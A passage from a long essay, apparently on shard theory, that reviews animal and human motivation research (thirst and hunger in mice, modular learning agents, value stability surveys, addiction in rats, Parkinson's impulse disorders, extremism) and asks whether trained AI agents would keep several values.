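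They then repeated the pulses with the spouts out of reach and no odours, so the mice had no choice to make. Over 61 pulses, brain activity moved on average towards the pattern that preceded water choices, then slowly returned. Some pulses again had no visible effect. This is good evidence that thirst shifts an internal state and that the shift is partly random, but each of these stimulation tests used only two mice.

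No region stood out as the place where switches begin, but the probes sampled only a small fraction of the brain and could have missed one. The hypothalamus and midbrain carried more information about the next choice than the cortex did. The basal ganglia may still release the chosen movement, but the results suggest that a state spread widely across the brain has often settled the choice before then.

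In this model, the hollow for food stays just as deep while the ball is in the hollow for water, so a need does not weaken when it temporarily loses control of behavior. Thirst would crowd out hunger only if something permanently flattened the food hollow, and nothing in the experiment did so.

### When hunger displaces other motives

Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, studied what happens when one option is missing, whereas the mice at the spouts always had both. They placed a sexually receptive female in a male mouse's home cage for 20 minutes, sometimes with food and sometimes without. They tested 16 males after free access to food, after an 18-hour fast and after a 48-hour fast. They also tested fed males while using light to activate neurons that normally signal hunger.

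With food in the cage, males spent less time on mating behaviour the longer they had fasted, and least when the light was activating their hunger neurons. Without food, they spent about the same time on it however hungry they were. Hunger had left their interest in mating intact, but they acted on it less when they could eat instead. Testing the males without food resembles the test suggested earlier for the household robot, in which someone clears away the clutter and the owner speaks.

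One explanation comes from Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which a large food deficit reduces the reward from other activities whether or not food is nearby. A reduced reward is still better than none, so a hungry male with no food may court a female because he has no better option. Another possibility is that hunger competes at full strength only when the animal sees or smells food, which would make it more like a shard with a trigger. Burnett and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

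In turn, males at every level of hunger ate less when a female was present, and after the researchers removed her they ate more than males that had not met one. Hungrier residents were less aggressive towards male intruders, especially with food around, but a male intruder did not reduce how much the residents ate. One motive can therefore suppress another without being suppressed as much in return.

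A starving animal may stop mating partly because its body is too depleted, and not only because hunger competes with the drive to mate. Female mice that had fasted for 48 hours were less receptive to males, but artificially activating their hunger neurons did not have this effect. Two days without food also reduces muscle, fat and blood sugar.

In fruit flies, the same neurons can strengthen one appetite and weaken another. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (Devineni and Scaplen, 2022) reviews work on two dopamine neurons that become more active when a fly lacks protein. One branch of these neurons promotes eating yeast, which is rich in protein, and another suppresses eating sugar. Protein deprivation also increases the number of connections on the yeast branch, so a need can change the brain's wiring as well as its activity.

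Flies also show the kind of persistence that Richman and colleagues found in mice. Devineni and Scaplen describe neurons in male flies that promote courtship and aggression. Briefly activating these neurons leaves the fly more inclined to court or fight for at least ten minutes, even though the neurons soon stop firing. Downstream cells evidently maintain the state.

### One learner for each need

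Evolution might have kept animals' needs separate by accident, or because an agent with separate needs copes better. Dulberg and colleagues tested the second possibility with simulated agents on a grid that had a different resource concentrated in each corner. An agent could see the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels, one for each resource. The levels started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. An agent that stayed in one corner would satisfy one need while the other three grew. Each agent had to learn to meet all four needs during a single life of 30,000 steps.

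The agent that Dulberg and colleagues call monolithic had a single network that learned how much each move would reduce the agent's total drive. Their modular agent had four smaller networks, each of which learned only how moves affected the one internal level assigned to it. Both agents had the same number of trainable parameters, about 1.09 million. The modular agent added up the four networks' ratings for each move and took the move with the highest total. For example, suppose the food network rates left at 3 and right at 2, the water network rates left at 0 and right at 2, and the other two rate both moves at 0. The totals are 3 for left and 4 for right, so the agent goes right even though left is better for food.

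Learning agents usually start with a period of random moves so that they don't settle on the first acceptable habit they find. Over a range from 1 step to 10,000, the monolithic agents did better the longer this period lasted, while the modular agents did about equally well at any length. With almost no random moves, the modular agents matched or beat the best monolithic agents. In a separate comparison, the modular agents also reached stable internal levels sooner.

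Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agents kept their other three levels steady, while the monolithic agents' other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover. The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments and that modular agents still coped well as the number of needs increased.

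Dulberg and colleagues attribute the better exploration to conflict between modules. When the water module determines where the agent goes, the agent reaches places that the food module would not have selected, and the food module learns what is there. Exploiting existing knowledge for one need therefore also serves as exploration for another. They also suggest that each module has a simpler problem to learn, because much of what matters to the whole agent is irrelevant to any single need. Their 2023 analysis supports both explanations.

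The test with the fixed level is less convincing than it looks, at least as the 2022 paper describes it, because some of the monolithic agents' trouble may come from the reward formula and not from having a single network. Both kinds of agent used Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2. For a module that regulates one level, this reduces to the squared deviation. For the monolithic agent, it is the square root of a sum of fourth powers, so one large deviation greatly reduces the reward for correcting any other. With one level stuck 15 units above its setpoint, the reward for bringing another level from 2 units away to 1 is about 0.03 for the monolithic agent and 3 for the module responsible for that level. Rewarding the monolithic agents for reducing the plain sum of squared deviations would make the comparison fairer.

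The modular design also avoids the feedback loop in which one shard supposedly deprives the others of reinforcement, because each module learns from every step, even when it is outvoted. A food module that has been outvoted a hundred times in a row has still learned from those moves, and its ratings will count for more when food runs low. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the design as an extension of Keramati and Gutkin's framework in which independent needs compete when the agent selects an action.

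However, the designers fixed the number of modules at four in advance, gave each its own reward and always included each in the sum. Training could change what a module had learned but could not remove the module. The simulations show that an agent with several needs can benefit from keeping them separate, but not that a single network trained on a single reward would divide itself this way, which is closer to what shard theory claims.

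### From innate needs to learned values

Two features make hunger and thirst hard to extinguish. Eating and drinking satisfy them for a while, which lets the animal act on other motives, and they return as the body uses up food and water. A mouse that ignored water for a day would end the day thirstier. A learned value may have neither feature. Nothing in the household robot is depleted when it neglects its owner, unless its developers build in a quantity that falls with neglect. Even in animals, some rewards, such as addictive drugs or electrical stimulation of the brain, can bypass the usual signals of having had enough.

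The experiments also measured innate needs, over periods ranging from about an hour to a few days. The mice had learned that licking a spout after a certain odour brings food or water. Shards are learned too, so they resemble the licking more than the thirst. Learned responses can disappear while the need behind them remains.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one that worked. The animals switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they had drunk enough. Their continuing need for water did not preserve the habit of pecking the green key once it stopped working. In shard terms, a lasting need ensures that some shards serving it will keep being reinforced. An agent with several such needs should keep several kinds of shard, though not necessarily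 the ones it started with.

For a second group in the same experiment, the yellow key sent water directly into the stomach through a tube. These animals never took to the key, although the water would have met their need just as well. In other tests, water by either route was equally effective at making an animal stop. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate what food or drink will do for the body, and rewards the action according to that estimate. The actual effect on the body determines when the animal has had enough.

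The estimate can be wrong. Saccharin tastes like sugar but supplies no energy. In the model, each sip is rewarded as if it reduced the animal's energy deficit, but the deficit doesn't shrink, so the tenth sip is as rewarding as the first. A hungry animal's attraction to real sugar weakens as it eats, whereas its attraction to saccharin would stay at full strength until something else, such as a full stomach, made it stop.

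## Do people keep several values, and when does one motive take over?

Unlike thirst, honesty may not become more urgent when a person neglects it. If people still keep several learned values for decades, bodily deficits can't be the whole explanation, and the human case supports shard theory better than hunger and thirst do. That support is weaker if one value comes to dominate in many people. Psychologists have followed the same people's values for years, and addiction researchers have studied what happens when one reward seems to displace all others.

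### A circle of opposed values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of values was used in the language model test described earlier, proposed that people in most cultures recognise ten broad kinds of value: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). He arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values tend to conflict.

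The circle has two main oppositions. Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, lies opposite conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers benevolence and universalism. For example, a manager who wants to advance and also to look after her colleagues has to choose between these aims when she could take sole credit for shared work. She may choose differently next month, and Schwartz's model does not require one value to dominate eventually.

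But opposed values do seem to change in opposite directions. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies that varied in country, language, population and the time between surveys. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values tended to become slightly more important too, while conflicting values tended to become less important.

Part of this could come from the scoring. Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, because some people rate everything highly. Suppose someone rates ten values and later raises only their rating of power, by one point. Their average rises by 0.1, so their score for power rises by 0.9 and each of the other nine values appears to fall by 0.1. But this would lower the other values equally, so it can't explain why neighbouring values rise. The pattern around the circle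 therefore suggests a real trade-off. Even so, a small shift against one value doesn't crowd it out unless such shifts continue in the same direction for years.

### How stable are people's priorities?

The largest sample is in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016), which followed 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75 over three years. Their value priorities were highly stable, except for conservation values among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards.

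Young adults change more. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people three times, four years apart, starting when they were between 20 and 28. They used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with various aims and asks how much each is like the respondent. For each value, the researchers measured rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores in consecutive surveys. It averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

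A correlation of 0.69 means that earlier scores accounted for about 48% of the differences between people's scores four years later. The rest includes real change and measurement error, since people won't give identical answers even if they fill in the same questionnaire twice in a week.

The figures are lower among adolescents. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of Schwartz's model with 19 values. Over three years, rank-order stability ranged from 0.30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. These results can't be compared exactly with those for young adults because the intervals and lists of values differ, but they fit the idea that people's values settle as they grow up.

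### A stable ranking can hide a change of values

Rank-order stability compares people with one another, so it can be perfect even when everyone's priorities change. Suppose that three people rate security and self-direction on a six-point scale, before and after a crime wave:

| | Security before | Security after | Self-direction, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
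| Clara | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Of the three people, Ana still cares the most about security and Clara the least, so the rank-order correlation for security is 1, as it is for self-direction. Yet all three used to rank self-direction first among their own values and now rank security first.

To detect this, researchers can correlate all of a person's ratings at one time with the same person's ratings later. Vecchione and Schwartz's group did this for their young adults. For three-quarters of them, the correlation exceeded 0.45 over the first four years and 0.61 over the second interval, so most kept much of their order of priorities. For the remaining quarter, the correlation was no higher than 0.45 over the first four years, which leaves room for considerable rearrangement.

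Some of the agreement also reflects an order of values that most people share. If nearly everyone rates benevolence above power, one person's ratings today will resemble a stranger's ratings in three years. In the adolescent study, the average correlation within a person was 0.66, and it fell to 0.45 after the researchers adjusted for the typical order of values.

None of these figures directly measures how many values a person has. Someone who rated power highest and everything else lowest in both surveys would have perfectly stable priorities. A better test would look at the gaps between each person's ratings. If one value usually comes to dominate, those gaps should widen with age as the favourite rises and the others fall, even if people have different favourites.

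Among Vecchione's young adults, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important on average over the eight years, while achievement became less important and openness to change stayed level. Power and self-transcendence are on opposite sides of the circle, so the group as a whole wasn't moving towards one side, although individual members may have been.

Questionnaires also measure only what people endorse. Someone could rate benevolence highly for thirty years while spending every evening at the office. The panel studies are therefore decent evidence that endorsed values seldom disappear within a few years, which counts against rapid crowding out and frequent removal on reflection. They are much weaker evidence about how people divide their time.

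### Conflict that doesn't go away

If a mind tends to merge or discard conflicting motives, conflict should be uncomfortable and people should work to end it. There is some evidence that conflict is uncomfortable. *Goal conflict and well-being* (Kelly, Mansell and Wood, 2015) reviewed research on conflict between goals, mixed feelings about a single goal, and gaps between who people are and who they want to be, and concluded that all three impede well-being. The evidence was weakest for conflict between goals, the one most like a conflict between shards.

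Neuroscience News' *Goal Conflict Linked to Psychological Distress* describes a survey of over 200 young adults by researchers at the University of Exeter and Edith Cowan University. Conflict between goals and mixed feelings about them were both associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that symptoms would get worse over the following month. The survey doesn't settle whether conflict causes distress, because a month is short and distress may itself make goals seem harder to combine. It also doesn't show that people resolve the conflict to escape the distress.

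People can also act without resolving a conflict between their goals. One way is to keep rival goals out of mind while working on the current one, which psychologists call *goal shielding*. A student revising for an exam may not think about her friends until she closes the book, then go out with them. Studying had only momentary control of her behavior, as food did in the mice that ate many times in a row before switching to water. Someone who saw her only in exam week might wrongly think she had given up her friends for her degree.

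### Ainslie's bargain between present and future

The psychiatrist George Ainslie studied a kind of conflict that goal shielding can't settle, in which a person wants one thing in advance and another when the time comes. He explained it by how people value delayed rewards. On his account, value falls with delay roughly as

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the value of the reward if it came immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so it is very steep for short delays and flatter for long ones.

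In an invented example, k is 1 per day, a drink tonight is worth 6 to someone, and waking with a clear head tomorrow is worth 10. The day before, the drink is worth 6/2 = 3 and the clear head 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drink is worth 6 and the clear head only 10/2 = 5, so they drink. If value instead fell by a fixed percentage each day, both options would gain by the same proportion as they came nearer, and the person would never change their mind.

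Ainslie thought that people limit these reversals by bargaining with their own future selves. The drinker knows that if they give in tonight they will probably give in tomorrow, because the situation will be the same. They can therefore treat tonight's decision as a decision about a whole series of evenings. From the point of view of tonight, four evenings of drinking are worth

6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5

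and four clear mornings are worth

5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8

so staying sober now wins. With only three evenings at stake, drinking would still win, by 11 to 10.8.

This bargain is more fragile than the values handshake, in which shards settle on a binding joint policy, because it depends entirely on what the drinker expects to do next. If they decide that tonight doesn't count because it is their birthday, they are back to comparing 6 with 5. That is why people who want to control a habit often prefer a rule with no exceptions, such as never drinking at home, to a rule to drink moderately.

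The desire to drink persists throughout. On most evenings another motive prevails because the rule gives future consequences more weight, but the desire regains control when the rule fails. Each motive again controls behavior only for a time, much like those of Udell's drinker, who swings between avoiding the bar and bingeing. Ainslie also worried that the bargain could work too well for some people. If they see every small pleasure as a precedent, they may give up most of them to protect their rules. This could make their lives very one-sided, even though they would still enjoy the things they refuse.

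### When money or status comes first

A person who puts one goal ahead of the rest may be worse off in other ways. Bradshaw and colleagues (2022) combined 105 studies, with 70,110 participants, on intrinsic aspirations, which include close relationships and personal growth, and extrinsic ones, which include wealth and fame. Intrinsic aspirations were correlated with higher well-being (0.24). Across all the ways of scoring them, extrinsic aspirations had almost no correlation with well-being (0.02).

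The results were different when the researchers measured how much a person's extrinsic aspirations predominated over their other aspirations. This predominance correlated at −0.22 with well-being and 0.23 with ill-being, such as anxiety. On this evidence, wanting to be rich does little harm, but people who want it more than everything else tend to have somewhat worse lives.

The second measure is ambiguous, though, because a person can score high on it by caring little about anything else. Suppose two people both rate wealth at 4. One rates relationships at 6, for an average of 5, so wealth is one point below the average. The other rates relationships at 2, for an average of 3, so wealth is one point above it. They want money equally, and the second may be less happy because they have little interest in other people. The studies are also correlational, so it may be that unhappy people turn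 to money for security.

If the link is causal, one-sided priorities lower well-being, which might push a person back towards balance. But a correlation of −0.22 explains only about 5% of the differences in well-being, so many people with predominantly extrinsic aims must be reasonably content and have no obvious reason to change.

### Rats that work for a current in the brain

Electrical self-stimulation is the classic example of one motive taking over in an animal. In experiments that began in the 1950s, researchers implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small current to areas involved in reward. Some rats pressed it persistently, and in some later experiments hungry rats kept pressing when they could have eaten.

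Unlike food, the current keeps its appeal however much of it the rat gets, much like the household robot's fixed reward for tidying. The result is one-sided allocation, and in extreme cases the rat starves. This isn't clearly crowding out, because the rat may still be just as hungry but choose the lever every time. An experimenter could test this by switching off the current and seeing whether the rat goes to the food.

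Self-stimulation can even draw on a social motive. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that some neurons were active when rats met younger rats, and that reactivating those neurons was enough to make rats stimulate themselves. These rats work for part of the brain activity of social contact without any contact, so nothing another animal does can end the interaction.

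### Cocaine or sweet water

Addictive drugs are closer to ordinary life, and for a long time they seemed to have a similar effect. Rats take a lot of cocaine when they have a cocaine lever and nothing else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats one lever that delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein and another that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats could try each lever twice, then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, in which taking one reward meant giving up the other.

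When cocaine and sweet water were both available, 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water. In a group of 43 that had never had either reward, the preference was reliable by the second day. Thirst did not explain it, because the rats weren't thirsty and chose cocaine over plain water. Saccharin's lack of calories did not explain it either, because sucrose worked as well. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, close to the level that causes convulsions, did not change the preference, and delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened it only slightly.

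Two further tests bear on whether one motive can displace another. In the first, 24 rats had learned to prefer a lever that delivered cocaine to one that delivered nothing. When the second lever began to deliver saccharin, they soon switched to it. In the second test, 11 rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg a day, the kind of escalation that is a hallmark of addiction. After ten days of choices, none of them preferred cocaine.

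These rats had already taken large amounts of cocaine, which strongly reinforces the actions leading to it, and they still wanted sweet water. Their case therefore differs from that of a person who refuses a first dose of heroin because they foresee its effects. The rats mostly chose saccharin, but they still chose the cocaine lever about 16% of the time.

The design may have helped the weaker option, because each session began by presenting the levers one at a time, and the rats usually pressed them, though they didn't have to. Without these sampling trials, a rat that always chose cocaine could have gone for weeks without discovering that the other lever had started to deliver saccharin. The usual argument for crowding out relies on this feedback loop, which the trials gave the rats a chance to break each day. People with an addiction don't necessarily get daily exposure to other things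 they might enjoy.

### How price and company change the choice

Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how much harder rats would work for saccharin-sweetened water than for cocaine. Cocaine always required two lever presses. As the researchers required more presses for saccharin, the rats gradually shifted to cocaine, and they chose the two equally often when saccharin required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it required 16 times as many, 10 of the 11 rats preferred cocaine. The same rats could therefore seem to be driven mainly by sweetness or by cocaine, depending on how many presses each required.

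The group also found that effort and choice can disagree as measures of a motive's strength, and that effort alone can be misleading. In one experiment, each reward required three more presses than the last, and the researchers recorded when the rat gave up. The rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for saccharin, yet most of the same rats chose saccharin when they could have only one. This seems to be because cocaine is a stimulant, and doses taken in quick succession make a rat press more vigorously. When the researchers imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward, the rats worked about equally hard for both.

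Over five years of experiments, only 16 of 184 rats (8.7%) preferred cocaine to saccharin. Even among the rats with the heaviest past cocaine use, the proportion stayed below 15%. The cocaine-preferring rats drank as much saccharin water as the others when it was the only option, so they hadn't lost interest in it.

Cantin and colleagues then restricted the food of three of these rats and offered them sucrose, which would have relieved their hunger, but they kept choosing cocaine. In eight ordinary rats under the same restriction, sucrose nearly doubled the amount of work they would do for the sweet drink before switching to the drug. Three rats is a very small sample, but their behaviour is the closest these experiments come to showing one motive taking over. By the definitions used here, it is severe one-sided allocation rather than a takeover, because all three still had an appetite for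 sweet water.

Monkeys may be more vulnerable to cocaine than rats. Lenoir and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even as they lost a lot of weight. In some of those experiments, getting food took ten times as much effort as getting cocaine, and most of the experiments offered little or no sweet food. But in one study where both took equal effort, every monkey chose the highest dose of cocaine over a sugar pellet. The pellet may have been too small or dry to compete, or cocaine may be more rewarding for primates.

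On the other side, Cantin and colleagues cite a well-known survey of American soldiers who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of whom had become physically dependent. About 90% stopped when they came home. In Vietnam, heroin was cheap and there was little else to do. Neither was true at home. The soldiers also left behind the places and people that had triggered their drug use, so the survey can't separate the effect of better alternatives from the effect of missing triggers.

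### Company against drugs and alcohol

Social contact can compete with drugs too. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro's group let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. According to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from NIDA, the US agency that funded the work, the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The effect was weaker when the door opened after a delay or when the researchers punished the rats for choosing company.

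The group also measured rats' desire for methamphetamine after they had stopped taking it. Some had stopped because the drug was no longer available, and others because they kept choosing company. In a 30-minute test on the first day, rats in both groups pressed the drug lever about 15 to 25 times on average. By the fifteenth day, the rats that had lost access to the drug pressed it about 35 to 38 times, while those that had chosen company still pressed it about 20 times.

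Choosing company therefore kept the craving from growing but did not remove it. The separate test, like the one proposed for the household robot, showed that those rats still wanted methamphetamine. Their daily choices alone might have suggested that social contact had replaced that motive, because they had almost completely stopped choosing the drug.

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a review, concludes that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when experiments give them broader choices. A later study by Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, suggests that this is too general. It offered rats either alcohol or time with another rat. In the first experiment, 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol. In the second, the other rat was a stranger, and the rats chose alcohol more than 96% of the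 time.

The researchers tried to strengthen the social motive by housing some rats alone for weeks. These rats pressed more than twice as often for company as rats that lived in groups, but they still chose alcohol almost every time both were available. They became indifferent between the two only when alcohol required 28 presses and company required two. Rats that lived in groups still favoured alcohol when it required 32 presses, although they completed fewer trials by then.

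The same laboratory had earlier found that only about 15% of Wistar rats choose alcohol over saccharin. So most of these rats prefer saccharin to alcohol and alcohol to social contact, whereas the rats in Venniro's experiments preferred social contact to heroin and methamphetamine. Whether a drug takes over depends on the alternative as well as the drug. Augier and colleagues suggest that alcohol and social contact may interact in some specific way. The strain of rat might also matter, since Venniro's group used a different one.

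The isolated rats also show that a motive's effect on choice can be a poor guide to its strength. Their desire for company grew considerably, but this did not visibly affect their choice between the two levers until alcohol became very hard to get.

### Gambling and shopping in Parkinson's disease

These rats all started with a normal reward system. In some people with Parkinson's disease, treatment changes the system itself. The disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to learn from reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists compensate by acting on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex uncontrollably, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

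Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years, interviewing them annually. Among patients who had no impulse control disorder at the start, they estimated that 51.5% of those who ever took an agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never did. The second figure is uncertain because only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist. Doctors decided who received the drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the risk was higher with larger doses and with longer treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug, which suggests that the drug was at least partly responsible.

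It would be natural to describe this as one motive taking over, but in many patients several grow at once. In a survey of 3,090 patients across the United States and Canada, MDedge, a medical news service, reported these rates at the time of the interview:

| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
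| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

These figures were presented at a conference, and NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study. The German clinical guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* reports that in a survey of more than 3,000 patients, about 14% had at least one impulse control disorder, and a third of those had more than one.

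In terms of shards, the agonist seems to strengthen a group of motives for quick rewards, so that they outweigh motives such as saving money or protecting a marriage. Which quick rewards a patient pursues presumably depends on what they already enjoyed and what is within reach. Patients can end up putting ruinous amounts of money and time into these rewards. The disorders usually fade after patients stop taking the drug, so the more careful motives probably persist during treatment, although the studies did not measure them.

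The disorders can last for years while treatment continues. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues re-examined 78 affected patients after an average of 4.4 years, and 53.8% still had a disorder. A smaller study, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, interviewed 28 patients again after a median of about 16 months. Half had improved, but 29% had got worse, and only one of the 23 taking an agonist had stopped it completely between the interviews. Evidently, people don't reliably return to balance on their own while the cause of the imbalance is still present.

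Stopping the drug is perhaps the clearest human example of removing a motive on reflection. A patient who gambles compulsively can decide that they don't want the habit and ask a doctor to stop the drug that supports it. Like a smoker who wants to lose the craving for cigarettes, the patient removes a motive they reject to protect others they endorse. But in Wirth and colleagues' study, rigidity worsened after changes of treatment in 11.5% of the patients who had started with a disorder, compared with 1.4% of the others. Some patients may reasonably keep an unwanted motive because the only way to remove it would make it harder for them to move.

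### Extremism as one need overriding the others

People can give up something as basic as food without any experimental change to their dopamine receptors, as hunger strikers do. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski explains such extreme behaviour as *motivational imbalance*. He argues that people's needs ordinarily restrain one another. Someone who wants respect usually won't starve or kill to get it, because they also want food, safety and their family's affection. When one need becomes strong enough to override the rest, people can do things that the other needs had ruled out. Kruglanski gives the need for significance, the wish to matter and to have others' respect, a central role in political violence. The same account covers people who ruin their health for a sport or a diet.

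Extreme behaviour need not mean that the other needs have gone, or even that they have become weak. Suppose that a person can either join a local campaign, which gives 2 units of significance and 2 of comfort, or go on hunger strike, which gives 6 units of significance and −3 of comfort. If significance has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the campaign is always worth 2. The hunger strike is worth

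6w − 3(1 − w) = 9w − 3

which exceeds 2 once w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A person with a weight of 0.55 stays with the campaign, and one with a weight of 0.57 stops eating, although comfort still has 43% of the weight in the second person's decisions. A small change in the strength of a motive can produce a drastic change in behaviour when the options themselves are far apart.

By this account, extremism starts as one-sided allocation. Goal shielding can make it more severe, because a person absorbed in a cause may not think about what they are losing. It becomes crowding out only if the neglected needs stop affecting behaviour even when the cause is no longer at stake. For example, a hunger striker who eats as soon as the government gives in has not lost the desire for food.

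How long the state lasts should depend partly on whether the neglected needs grow. Suppose that after some weeks the hunger strike takes away 6 units of comfort instead of 3. The strike is then worth 12w − 6, which is more than the campaign is worth only if w exceeds 2/3. Someone with a weight of 0.6 would have started the strike and would now give it up. Hunger grows when it is neglected, but a person who drops their friends for a cause may miss them less after a year than after a month.

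Extreme groups can also remove the pressure by meeting members' other needs themselves. A member who finds friends, meals, a spouse and a sense of safety inside the movement can give it all their time without going short of much. They still have several needs, so this arrangement could last far longer than a hunger strike because the movement meets most of them. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the member had one motive or several. If the member left or the movement collapsed, what they missed would help show which needs it had met. Someone who had joined mainly for company might be satisfied with a choir, while someone who needed to matter might look for another cause.

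## What human and animal motivation can show about trained agents

Most people keep several motives for decades, and even a hunger striker usually still wants food. Whether this tells us anything about AI systems depends on what keeps those motives going. The argument from biology has three premises:

1. People learn most of their values through reinforcement.
2. Those values stay plural throughout life.
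3. Whatever keeps them plural in people will also be present in a trained agent.

If all three claims are true, we should expect a trained agent to keep several values too. The claim about trained agents is the weakest, though critics have written most about whether people learn their values.

### Do people learn their values?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too blank. The theory allows for a few crude innate rewards and leaves the rest to experience, whereas twin and adoption studies find genetic influence on nearly every value that differs between people. Miller put the heritability of political values, the share of their variation within the populations studied that genetic differences account for, at about 40%.

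For many traits, heritability also increases with age. Miller took this as further evidence against shard theory, because genes should matter less as people grow up if innate rewards only start the learning process. Byrnes, whose account of the brain shaped shard theory, found the increase unsurprising because he thinks innate circuits supply reward signals throughout life and differ from person to person. He imagines a girl whose circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing, though he admits he doesn't know what kind of reward could do this. She may never hear such ideas in a sheltered childhood, but by adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has had more chances to find views that suit her. Innate rewards can also change without any learning, as when sex drive rises at puberty.

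Byrnes guesses that describing the innate circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), so he doesn't consider them crude, but he thinks describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Genes contribute to a person's taste in scenery, for example, but no gene makes someone fond of the Charles River in particular. That fondness might come from the inherited taste combined with a first kiss on the riverbank.

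Pope and Turner replied that they had never meant to deny genetic influence. Pope expects genes to explain roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. The disagreement is over how genes influence values. A concept such as death is learned, probably in different neurons in each brain, so Pope and Turner doubt that genes could wire fear directly to it. Genes can build circuits that respond to simpler signals, and learning can then connect those signals to concepts.

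Pope described to Filan an experiment in which rats had very salty water sprayed into their mouths and learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although their every experience of it had been unpleasant. Pope, like Byrnes, thinks the rats had learned to predict where the taste of salt would come from, and an innate circuit could then make that source attractive as soon as the body seemed to need salt.

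Under the simple update rule from the start of this account of shards, the rats would have stayed away, because punishment makes an action less likely and only a new reward makes it more likely again. Filan raised this difficulty, and Pope answered that the difference is smaller than it looks, because a learner can store which actions led to which outcomes and then act to get whichever outcome it currently needs. He compared this to training a language model on text labeled as good or bad, so that users can later ask for either. The comparison is fair, but evolution supplied the labels for rats, and someone has to choose them for a language model.

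Miller was not persuaded that genes face any such obstacle. He argued that evolution can shape a brain without understanding it, and that nobody can trace how genes build a hand either. He gave the example of jumping spiders, whose extra eyes face backwards and detect predators. Turner saw three possibilities: genes can specify a fear of death directly, they can't, or they can do so only by means that AI developers lack. He thought the second was most likely.

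People could learn their values even if those values are heritable, because genes can act through the rewards that guide learning. Heritability measures only differences between people, so it is also weak evidence of how many values each person has. But both accounts weaken the inference from people to machines. Miller's view is that evolution built many separate motives into people, while Byrnes's is that it built an intricate reward system that keeps supporting many separate motives. Neither view implies that reinforcement by itself would have produced the same variety.

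### Would longer lives or stronger minds change the result?

Surveys that follow the same people over several years give the second premise decent support, at least for the values people endorse. Herd suggests in *The alignment stability problem* that the stability of people's values may depend on their short lives and limited ability to change themselves.

Because human lives are short, they provide strong evidence against a fast collapse onto one value but hardly any against a slow one. If each person had a 1% chance per year of collapsing permanently onto one value, about 45% would have done so after 60 years, and we would have noticed. If the annual chance were 0.1%, about 6% would have collapsed, and psychologists might attribute those cases to illness or fanaticism. Over a thousand years, the same 0.1% annual chance would affect 63% of people.

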